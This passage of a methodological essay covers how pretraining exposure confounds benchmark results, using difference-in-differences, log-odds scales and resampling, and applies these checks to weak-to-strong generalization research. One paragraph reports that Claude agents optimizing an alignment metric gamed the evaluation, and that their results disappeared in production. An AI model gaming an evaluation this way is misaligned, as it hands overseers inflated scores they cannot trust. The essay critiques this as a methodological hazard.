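The top two rows are still informative because they use the same test and the same type of network. Replacing ImageNet-21k with Tiny-ImageNet lowered DualPrompt's score by 8.5 points and APG's by only 1.1, so APG depends less on strong pretraining than DualPrompt. A researcher who tested only with ImageNet-21k weights would have missed most of the difference, and in the five-batch version would have found APG a point behind.

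The results can't show how much of this comes from exposure to the CIFAR-100 classes, because ImageNet-21k is also larger and more varied than Tiny-ImageNet, and Tiny-ImageNet may share classes with CIFAR-100 too. A better comparison would be between the 611-class encoder that Kim and colleagues trained and one trained after removing other classes.

### Ceilings and scales

APG's lead over DualPrompt was smaller with ImageNet-21k weights than with Tiny-ImageNet weights partly, but not entirely, because there was less left to gain. Tang and colleagues also trained the whole network on all the classes at once, which gives an approximate upper limit of 91.53% with ImageNet-21k weights and 88.44% with Tiny-ImageNet weights. DualPrompt was 3.9 points below the limit with the ImageNet-21k weights and 9.3 points below it with the Tiny-ImageNet weights. But APG also closed a smaller share of the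 gap with ImageNet-21k weights, 26% compared with 90%.

As this case shows, the real ceiling is often well below 100%. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, prove that when a method adds computer-generated images to a classifier's training set, the gain can't exceed the difference between the baseline's expected error and the lowest error a network of that type could reach. In their experiments on the two CIFAR datasets, the most accurate of four network types gained the least. Neither the generators nor the classifiers were pretrained, so exposure can't explain the smaller gain. A negative interaction in a two-by-two design may likewise reflect only the exposed encoder's higher baseline.

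One way to check is to repeat the calculation on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The most common choice is log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the accuracy as a fraction. In example 1, the gain from 80% to 84% is 0.27 on this scale and the gain from 60% to 72% is 0.54. The method still gains more on the clean encoder, but twice as much instead of three times. If the classifier had reached 87.3% on the exposed encoder, both gains would have been 0.54, and the interaction would have disappeared on the log-odds scale while remaining at almost −5 in percentage points.

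*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls an interaction that disappears in this way "removable", and *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for each scale. APG's result does not depend on the choice of scale, because its lead is still larger with Tiny-ImageNet weights (0.61) than with ImageNet-21k weights (0.10) on the log-odds scale.

Percentage points are the natural scale for estimating how many more photographs the system will label correctly. Log-odds are more useful for checking whether a ceiling could explain the interaction. Researchers should choose the main scale before they see the results, and report both if the two scales lead to different conclusions.

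Comparisons of accuracy losses also need to account for chance. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that falls from 60% to 50% and from 95% to 79.2% are equally large in relative terms. But in a task with two equally common classes, where chance is 50%, the first removes all of the system's accuracy above chance and the second removes 35% of it. Grisi et al. therefore divide each loss by the difference between the starting score and chance.

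If a method helps on one encoder and hurts on the other, changing the measurement scale can't remove that interaction. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, fine-tuning went from improving models' predictions of the MATH test solutions to worsening them at about 10 copies of the test set. Yet when the numbers in the problems were new, fine-tuning helped in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models were learning while they forgot stored solutions, so a negative method gain on an exposed model doesn't prove that the method taught it nothing. The experiment had only one model for each combination of size and number of copies, so the exact crossover point is uncertain.

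### Comparing encoders that already exist

Most researchers can't pretrain a clean encoder, but they may be able to download several encoders with different pretraining histories. Simply comparing exposed and unexposed encoders would mix the effect of exposure with differences in general quality, and comparing exposed and unexposed test data would mix it with differences in difficulty. For example, *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) measures the gains of 27 released models over a common kind of reference. The gains average 6.9 points on seven benchmarks that overlap heavily with a public training corpus and 5.0 points on the others, but those seven may have offered more room for improvement.

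Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It takes the calculation for encoders A and B in the section on unexposed test cases and applies it to groups of encoders.

Grisi and colleagues used this idea on 20 frozen encoders for microscope images of tissue. One of them, Midnight-12k, had a large lead on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the public archive on which its developers had trained it. To find out whether exposure was the reason, Grisi and colleagues turned to images of the oesophagus, of which 2,500 came from TCGA and 13,800 from three other collections. For each image they computed

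r = distance to images of other tissue types from the same hospital / distance to images of the same tissue type from other hospitals

using the average distance to the five nearest images of each kind. A high r means that the encoder groups images by biology and not by hospital. They then divided each encoder's typical r on TCGA images by its typical r on the others:

| Encoders | Median r on TCGA, relative to other collections |
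|---|---|
| 9 exposed to TCGA | 1.36 times |
| 11 others | 1.26 times |
| DINOv2, trained on ordinary photographs | 1.21 times |

Every encoder did better on the TCGA images, including DINOv2, which had no pathology training. Most of the 36% improvement among exposed encoders is therefore not due to exposure. Because these are ratios, we divide them to find the extra improvement, which is 1.36 / 1.26 = 1.08, or about 8%.

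Even this 8% is uncertain. If we pick one exposed and one unexposed encoder at random from the published results, the exposed one has the larger improvement 69% of the time. With groups of nine and eleven, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one case in seven (p ≈ 0.15). The encoders are also not fully independent, since some come from the same developers and one exposed encoder was trained to imitate an unexposed one.

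Midnight-12k improved 2.5-fold, far more than any other encoder, but it also led on the images from outside TCGA. Grisi and colleagues conclude that exposure amplified its advantage but did not create it. This is plausible, though Phikon, another encoder trained only on TCGA, improved just 1.35-fold, so something else about Midnight-12k may explain its larger improvement.

The analysis measures a property of the encoders, not the gain from a method. To study a method, a researcher would run both it and the baseline on every encoder, then use the method's gain over the baseline in place of the score.

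### What the comparison assumes

Difference-in-differences comes from economics, where researchers might compare how wages changed in states that raised the minimum wage with how they changed over the same period in states that did not. It depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that wages in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the increase. Here, the assumption is that exposed encoders would have improved on TCGA images as much as the others did if their developers had not trained them on TCGA.

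Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale. If the TCGA images multiply every encoder's r by 1.26, an encoder that starts at 1.5 gains 0.39 and one that starts at 4 gains 1.04, so the trends are parallel as ratios but not as differences. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that trends parallel on one scale will generally not be parallel on another.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that the choice of scale is harmless essentially only when part of the population is as good as randomly assigned to the two groups and the rest would not have changed over time. Encoders are unlikely to meet this condition, because developers choose public archives like TCGA for reasons such as cost and access. Among the exposed encoders, Prost40M trained on about 2,000 slides and Phikon on 6,000, while Virchow2, which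 is not known to be exposed, trained on 3.1 million.

A researcher must also know which encoders were exposed. Several developers disclose only part of their pretraining data, so some of the eleven "unexposed" encoders may have trained on TCGA images, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Incomplete records can also leave the groups unbalanced. In *When, Not How Much* (2026), a study of forecasting models, only 12 model-dataset pairs had documentation indicating that the dataset was not in the pretraining data. Eight of these involved two datasets, so a difference between the exposed and unexposed pairs could reflect the datasets rather than exposure.

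Some fields have better comparison groups. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of 94 prediction tasks on biomedical tables, includes several models pretrained only on synthetic tables. These models cannot have trained on the real test data, although they may differ from the exposed models in other ways.

Grouping encoders after seeing the results makes the comparison much weaker. *AnchorUp* (2026) reports that a technique for sharpening image features helps some encoders and hurts others. The three encoders trained with captions had better results from it than any of the four trained without them. If the technique's effect had nothing to do with pretraining, three encoders named in advance would have a 1 in 35 chance of taking the top three places. But seven encoders can be grouped in many ways, and some grouping will often fit by chance. The paper acknowledges that the grouping was chosen after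 the results were known.

### How uncertain the interaction is

An interaction is harder to measure than a gain because it combines the errors of four scores instead of two. Suppose the accuracies in example 1 come from a test with 1,000 photographs. If the errors in the four scores are independent, the 95% interval is about 4 ± 3.4 points for the gain on the exposed encoder and −8 ± 5.3 points for the interaction. With 200 photographs, the interval for the interaction would run from −20 to +4. In practice, the four systems are tested on the same photographs and often make the same mistakes, which usually narrows the interval.

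A wide interval around zero is weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter. *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026) tested whether a method's effect changed when the evaluation was limited to items without copies or variants in the training data. The estimated change was +2.0 points, with an interval from −22.8 to +26.0. The paper correctly attributes the interval's width to the small number of items and does not take the result as evidence that overlap was harmless.

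These intervals cover only the choice of test items. Pretraining is also partly random, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in this randomness. They froze each copy and trained a classifier on its features to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Overall accuracy hardly varied, but a measure of gender bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across copies. With only one exposed and one clean encoder, a researcher could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of exposure.

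Their remedy, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples the encoders and the test items together. For a two-by-two design, it works like this:

1. Draw a random set of exposed encoders from those available, allowing repeats, and do the same for the clean ones.
2. Draw a random set of test items in the same way.
3. Compute the four average scores, using the same draws for the baseline and the method, and then the interaction.
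4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Using the same draws in step 3 matters because an encoder that happens to be good usually raises both scores. This luck cancels out in the method gain, but not in the exposure effect if the exposed and clean encoders come from unrelated training runs.

Resampling only one source of error can give false confidence. When Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias, they got p = 0.005 by resampling only the encoders and p = 0.053 by resampling only the test items. Resampling both gave p = 0.132.

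This procedure needs several copies of each encoder, but most studies have only one. Different public encoders are not a substitute. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests six and treats the averages as a description of those six only, because the encoders are not random repetitions of the same training. With so few encoders, showing every result is better than calculating an interval that overstates the certainty.

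### What a paper should report

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines what developers disclose about pretraining, using criteria from a transparency index. For train–test overlap, a developer must report the overlap for every capability evaluation it publishes, and explain how it was computed. Researchers who use someone else's encoder depend on this information, but they can report the following themselves:

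- the exact version of the encoder, and its exposure to each test dataset at the level of items, classes and domain, with "unknown" where the records are missing
- the scores of the method and the best simple baseline on the same encoder, along with the chance level and an estimate of the highest attainable score
- all four scores, if there is a clean encoder, and both method gains before any division of credit
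- the interaction on the scale chosen in advance, and whether its interval covers test items, pretraining runs or both
- the number of encoders, and whether the researcher grouped them before or after seeing the results.

If the audit finds overlap and no clean encoder exists, reporting results with and without the exposed data is still useful. *TabBioMed* does this for its ranking of 21 models. Fifteen of the 94 tasks share source data with the pretraining of at least one model, and four of the five models with the best average rank stay in the top five without those tasks. The remaining tasks may be easier or harder for some models, so this shows that the ranking is fairly stable, but not that exposure had no effect.

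The main claim should match the experimental design. A paper that tested only the exposed encoder from example 1 could report that the classifier "improves accuracy by 4 points on an encoder pretrained on the test species". If it tested both encoders, it could add that the gain was 12 points when those species were absent from pretraining.

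## Applying the checks to weak-to-strong generalization

AI developers usually teach a language model to behave well by having people rate its answers. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, its users may not be able to tell whether the code is safe. Alignment researchers therefore want to know whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full ability of a stronger model.

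Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this question with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They hoped that the strong model would not have to learn new abilities from the supervisor, since it may already be able to do the task after pretraining and only need to learn which task people want it to do. The strong model corresponds to the encoder in the earlier experiments, and training it on the supervisor's labels is the method. Unusually, the method is meant to draw on what the encoder learned in pretraining, which makes it harder to say when pretraining has contaminated the result.

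### Labels from a weaker model

The experiment requires three models:

1. The supervisor is a small pretrained model. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned it on half of the examples, with correct labels, and then had it label the other half.
2. The student is a larger pretrained model that they fine-tuned on the supervisor's imperfect labels.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels.

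Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling's score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language questions, the PGR was often above 50% for the largest students, but on the preference task it was usually about 10%. Adding a "confidence loss", which strengthens the student's own predictions even when they disagree with the supervisor, raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25%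 to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

PGR measures progress from the supervisor's score, not from the score the strong model could reach without the weak labels. Suppose the strong model in the example above already scores 70% when a researcher simply asks it the questions. The weak labels have then added only 2 points, although the PGR is still 0.6. To find the method gain, we also need to measure this baseline.

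### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because of what they call pretraining leakage: "Our pretraining data implicitly contains supervision from humans." For example, they think it highly likely that the pretraining data contained questions similar in some form to those in SciQ, one of their tasks, which consists of simple science questions. This is mostly structure overlap, because the strong models were pretrained on examples of people doing the same kinds of task well. A few imperfect labels might therefore be enough to bring out an ability the models already had.

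A superhuman model might learn things that nobody has written down, for example through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to bring out. They also suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, but have not tested this.

PGR does not cancel the effect of leakage. If, without the exposure, the student in the example would have scored 63% and the ceiling 75%, the PGR would have been 3 / 15 = 0.2 instead of 0.6. Leakage could also make the PGR too low if it raised the ceiling's score much more than the student's.

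Human text may also matter because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The students in these experiments had no special training in imitating small language models. To see how much this matters, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The students' pretraining was the same as before, so exposure to a task does not guarantee a high PGR.

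### AlexNet as a supervisor for DINO

Burns and colleagues also ran a partial control for leakage, using images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were linear probes on frozen features from DINO, a family of encoders that learn from images without labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, and the probes trained on those labels. The ceiling was the same kind of probe trained on correct labels. These are the accuracies on the other 10,000 images:

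| DINO encoder | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

With 10,000 test images, gains of 4.1 and 7.6 points are far too large to be chance. The student on the better encoder, ViT-B/8, gained more points but has the lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher. A researcher who compared the encoders by PGR alone would miss that the ViT-B/8 student is more accurate.

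In the control, DINO saw no class labels during pretraining, so the probes had to learn the class names from AlexNet's labels. With random labels instead, we would expect the probes to do no better than chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes. The probes therefore needed the weak labels, but it is much less clear that a language model needs them when it can already answer the questions.

But structure overlap probably remains, as it did with DINOv2 in the continual-learning experiments. DINO's developers trained it on ImageNet's training images, which include many pictures of each test class. Such an encoder may already group pictures of zebras together, so that AlexNet's labels only have to identify the group. Burns and colleagues conclude that the experiment is free of pretraining leakage. That is fair if leakage means human answers, since a superhuman model's training data may likewise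 cover a subject extensively without including the answers. But the experiment doesn't show that the method works for classes that are new to the encoder. A concept such as "safe code" also may not form as distinct a group as zebras do.

### Hundreds of checkpoints

Another approach is to vary the amount of pretraining by using checkpoints, copies of a model saved during pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with supervisors such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. One task was to predict which of two answers is more helpful, and the other was to predict which is less harmful. Each task had 4,000 examples for training the ceiling, 4,000 for the weak labels and 4,000 for testing.

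The students failed to beat their supervisor at roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. Accuracy then rose and levelled off, with some fluctuation. OLMo followed the same pattern. Yao and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong generalization emerges in a "phase transition" during pretraining and is not innate.

The transition comes very early. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start of training, so the first 15 cover only about 3% of it. A model at that stage has barely learned English, while its supervisor, though smaller, is fully trained. The student may have failed because it was not yet stronger than its supervisor. The published curves compare the student with its supervisor but not with its own ceiling. Plotting the ceiling too would show which checkpoints had a gap to recover.

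Yao and colleagues also found that students did better at checkpoints where a linear probe trained on correct labels did better. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in student accuracy, depending on the model and task. They describe the students as linear classifiers on a frozen model, but also refer to fine-tuning the models. If the models were frozen, this correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the student was itself a linear probe trained on worse labels.

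### Why a good starting point helps

The paper's theory uses a simplified task in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in a space of d dimensions, which the student has to find. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Building on an earlier proof, Yao and colleagues show that if the student starts from a random direction and the number of examples is only proportional to d, training makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels.

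In the theory, pretraining finds the strongest pattern in the unlabelled data. If that pattern points roughly in the correct direction, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the truth more strongly than the supervisor's errors pull it away. The expected error after T steps is then, apart from a term that vanishes as d grows, at most

w × (error at the edge of the region) + (1 − w) × (error floor)

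The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks as T grows. The error floor is higher when the supervisor's labels are more biased or the training steps are larger. In three examples, the proof guarantees a region of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the correct direction, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees. Simulated students that trained for too long drifted back towards their supervisor's errors.

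The theory shows how pretraining could make weak supervision work, but not that pretraining is always necessary. It assumes a task that is too hard to learn from a random start, even with correct labels, so a model without pretraining has no hidden ability for a supervisor to bring out.

### Confounder or mechanism

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also treats pretraining as part of the explanation. In its mathematical model, the strong network already has separate groups of neurons for different tasks before it receives any weak labels. On this view, subtracting everything that came from pretraining makes no sense as a correction to a weak-to-strong result, because the method is supposed to use what the network learned in pretraining.

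I would use the word "confounder" only for human-written examples of good answers, which a superhuman model may lack for the tasks that matter. General knowledge and good features are part of the mechanism, and future models will have those too. The checkpoint study can't separate the effect of better features from the effect of more exposure to human judgements, because later checkpoints have both.

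Some weak-to-strong gains need no pretraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second learns. They prove that a student can outperform its teacher if training stops early enough. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that in one such setting the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. They also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

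*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small image network that starts from random weights. Suppose a weak teacher can recognize dogs by their faces but not by their tails. It correctly labels pictures that show both, and a stronger student can learn about tails from those pictures. The student can then recognize a dog from its tail alone, where the teacher can only guess. When the network trained until it matched all the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, most of this advantage disappeared.

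Yao and colleagues accept these results and limit their own claim to large language models. But the results mean that a student's lead over its supervisor is not in itself evidence of hidden knowledge, because the student may have filtered out the supervisor's errors or learned a new pattern from examples the supervisor labelled correctly. Burns and colleagues saw this filtering in a test with probes on SciQ. Students became much more accurate than their labels when correct labels were flipped at random to match a weak model's accuracy, but hardly improved when they could easily reproduce the supervisor's errors.

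### Audits and baselines

Calculating PGR requires knowing the correct answers, so nobody can calculate it for a model whose knowledge people cannot verify. Researchers have to run the checks beforehand on tasks with known answers, then decide whether the results are likely to carry over to that model.

An audit would show how much human supervision the pretraining data contained. Outsiders can't search the GPT-4 family's pretraining data, but Burns and colleagues disclose that the chess games in it all came from players rated 1800 or higher. Pythia is easier to audit. Its training data date from 2020 and the two preference datasets from 2022, so the training data can't include items from those datasets, though they surely contain other human judgements about helpful and harmful behaviour. A high PGR would be encouraging for models with knowledge that humans haven't written down if the pretraining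 data contained little human supervision on the task, but it tells us little about such models if the data contained a lot.

Burns and colleagues partly ran the encoder-only baseline by prompting the strong models without fine-tuning them. On seven language tasks, prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but much better for the largest. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models were competitive with full fine-tuning on many tasks. On chess, students trained by very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model before fine-tuning, so the method gain in those cases was negative.

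Fine-tuning models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels improved the average score over all puzzles, but on the hard ones the models did no better than before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Any plan in which people label only the cases they understand could have the same problem. If training on weak labels does no better than a simple prompt, a good score shows only that the knowledge was easy to reach, and knowledge missing from human text may be harder to reach.

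The same paper comes close to a matched-probe comparison. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% on the original model's features and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, so fine-tuning made the correct answers easier to read from the features. Repeating the probe after fine-tuning on random labels would show whether the improvement came from the weak labels or just from more training on the same texts. If it came from the labels, weak supervision could make a model's hidden knowledge easier to find, even when the model's own answers still repeat the supervisor's mistakes.

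A high PGR may also reflect how hard researchers have optimized for it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, with a small Qwen model supervising a larger one. Claude agents then reached 0.97 on a chat dataset in five more days. Anthropic acknowledges in its technical report that the agents gamed the evaluation in unexpected ways and that researchers need measures that resist overfitting. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results disappeared in production. A method that works only on the models and data used to develop it is a poor choice when nobody can check the answers.

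### Noise in place of the weak labels

The null-signal control would replace the supervisor's labels with random ones. Burns and colleagues varied the kinds of error in the labels but kept the share of correct labels the same, so the labels still carried information about the task.

The control matters most for the confidence loss. For the largest students, the loss eventually gives 75% of the weight to the student's own predictions and only 25% to the supervisor's labels. As with random rewards in reinforcement learning, this might strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. If students did almost as well with random labels, most of the PGR would come from those existing tendencies. That would be worrying for a model that people can't check, because their labels would have little influence on what it does. If accuracy instead fell to chance, we would know that the labels matter.

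Even then, the student might only be using the labels to identify the task. To test this, a researcher could swap in labels for a related task, such as whether an answer is polite instead of whether it is true. A student that still gave true answers would be relying more on its pretraining than on the supervisor's labels.

*CritICL* (2026) applies a control of this kind to a related method, which improves a strong model's reasoning by adding critiques of a weaker model's mistakes to the prompt. Shuffling the labels used to choose the critiques made the results worse, as did using generic critiques. This suggests that information about the weak model's mistakes contributes to the gain, at least in that method.

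### Questions and students without the exposure

Researchers could also sort the test questions by exposure and calculate a separate PGR for each group. Each group would have its own supervisor score and ceiling, which would partly correct for differences in difficulty. If PGR stayed high on the unexposed questions, leakage would be less of a concern.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) did something similar for ordinary fine-tuning. The model had to give the identifier codes of terms in Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions. Before fine-tuning, the study sampled many varied answers to see whether the model could ever produce the right code. It then tested the model on 379 terms that were not in the fine-tuning data. The model learned to answer some of the roughly 40 terms whose codes it had produced before fine-tuning, and almost none of the others. Identifier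 codes are arbitrary, so a model can hardly work them out without having seen them. Skills such as judging computer code may generalize better, but the result shows how badly fine-tuning can fail when pretraining left no relevant knowledge to elicit.

The preference datasets are newer than Pythia's training data, but they test familiar human judgements. A better test would use problems that people rarely write about but whose answers can be computed, like the long arithmetic expressions that Wu and colleagues generated. The strong model would first need to learn the skill from rewards instead of human solutions. If weak labels could then elicit that skill, this would be direct evidence that the method can elicit knowledge that people haven't written down.

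The DINO experiment comes closest to using a clean encoder, but none of these studies pretrained two otherwise identical strong models with and without human examples of the task. Chess would be a practical place to start. A researcher could pretrain one small model on games between strong players and another on the same number of games between weak players, then train both on the same weak labels. The second model would have learned the rules and many positions without seeing much expert play. Its ceiling would have to be well above the supervisor's score to leave a gap to recover.

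Adding a prompted baseline for each model gives a two-by-two design. If the weak labels improve both models by about the same amount, leakage probably doesn't explain the method's gain. If they help only the model that saw expert play, the method depends on human examples and may fail on superhuman knowledge. They could also help the other model more, because a simple prompt would bring out less of what it knows. Today's experiments would then understate how useful weak supervision could be.
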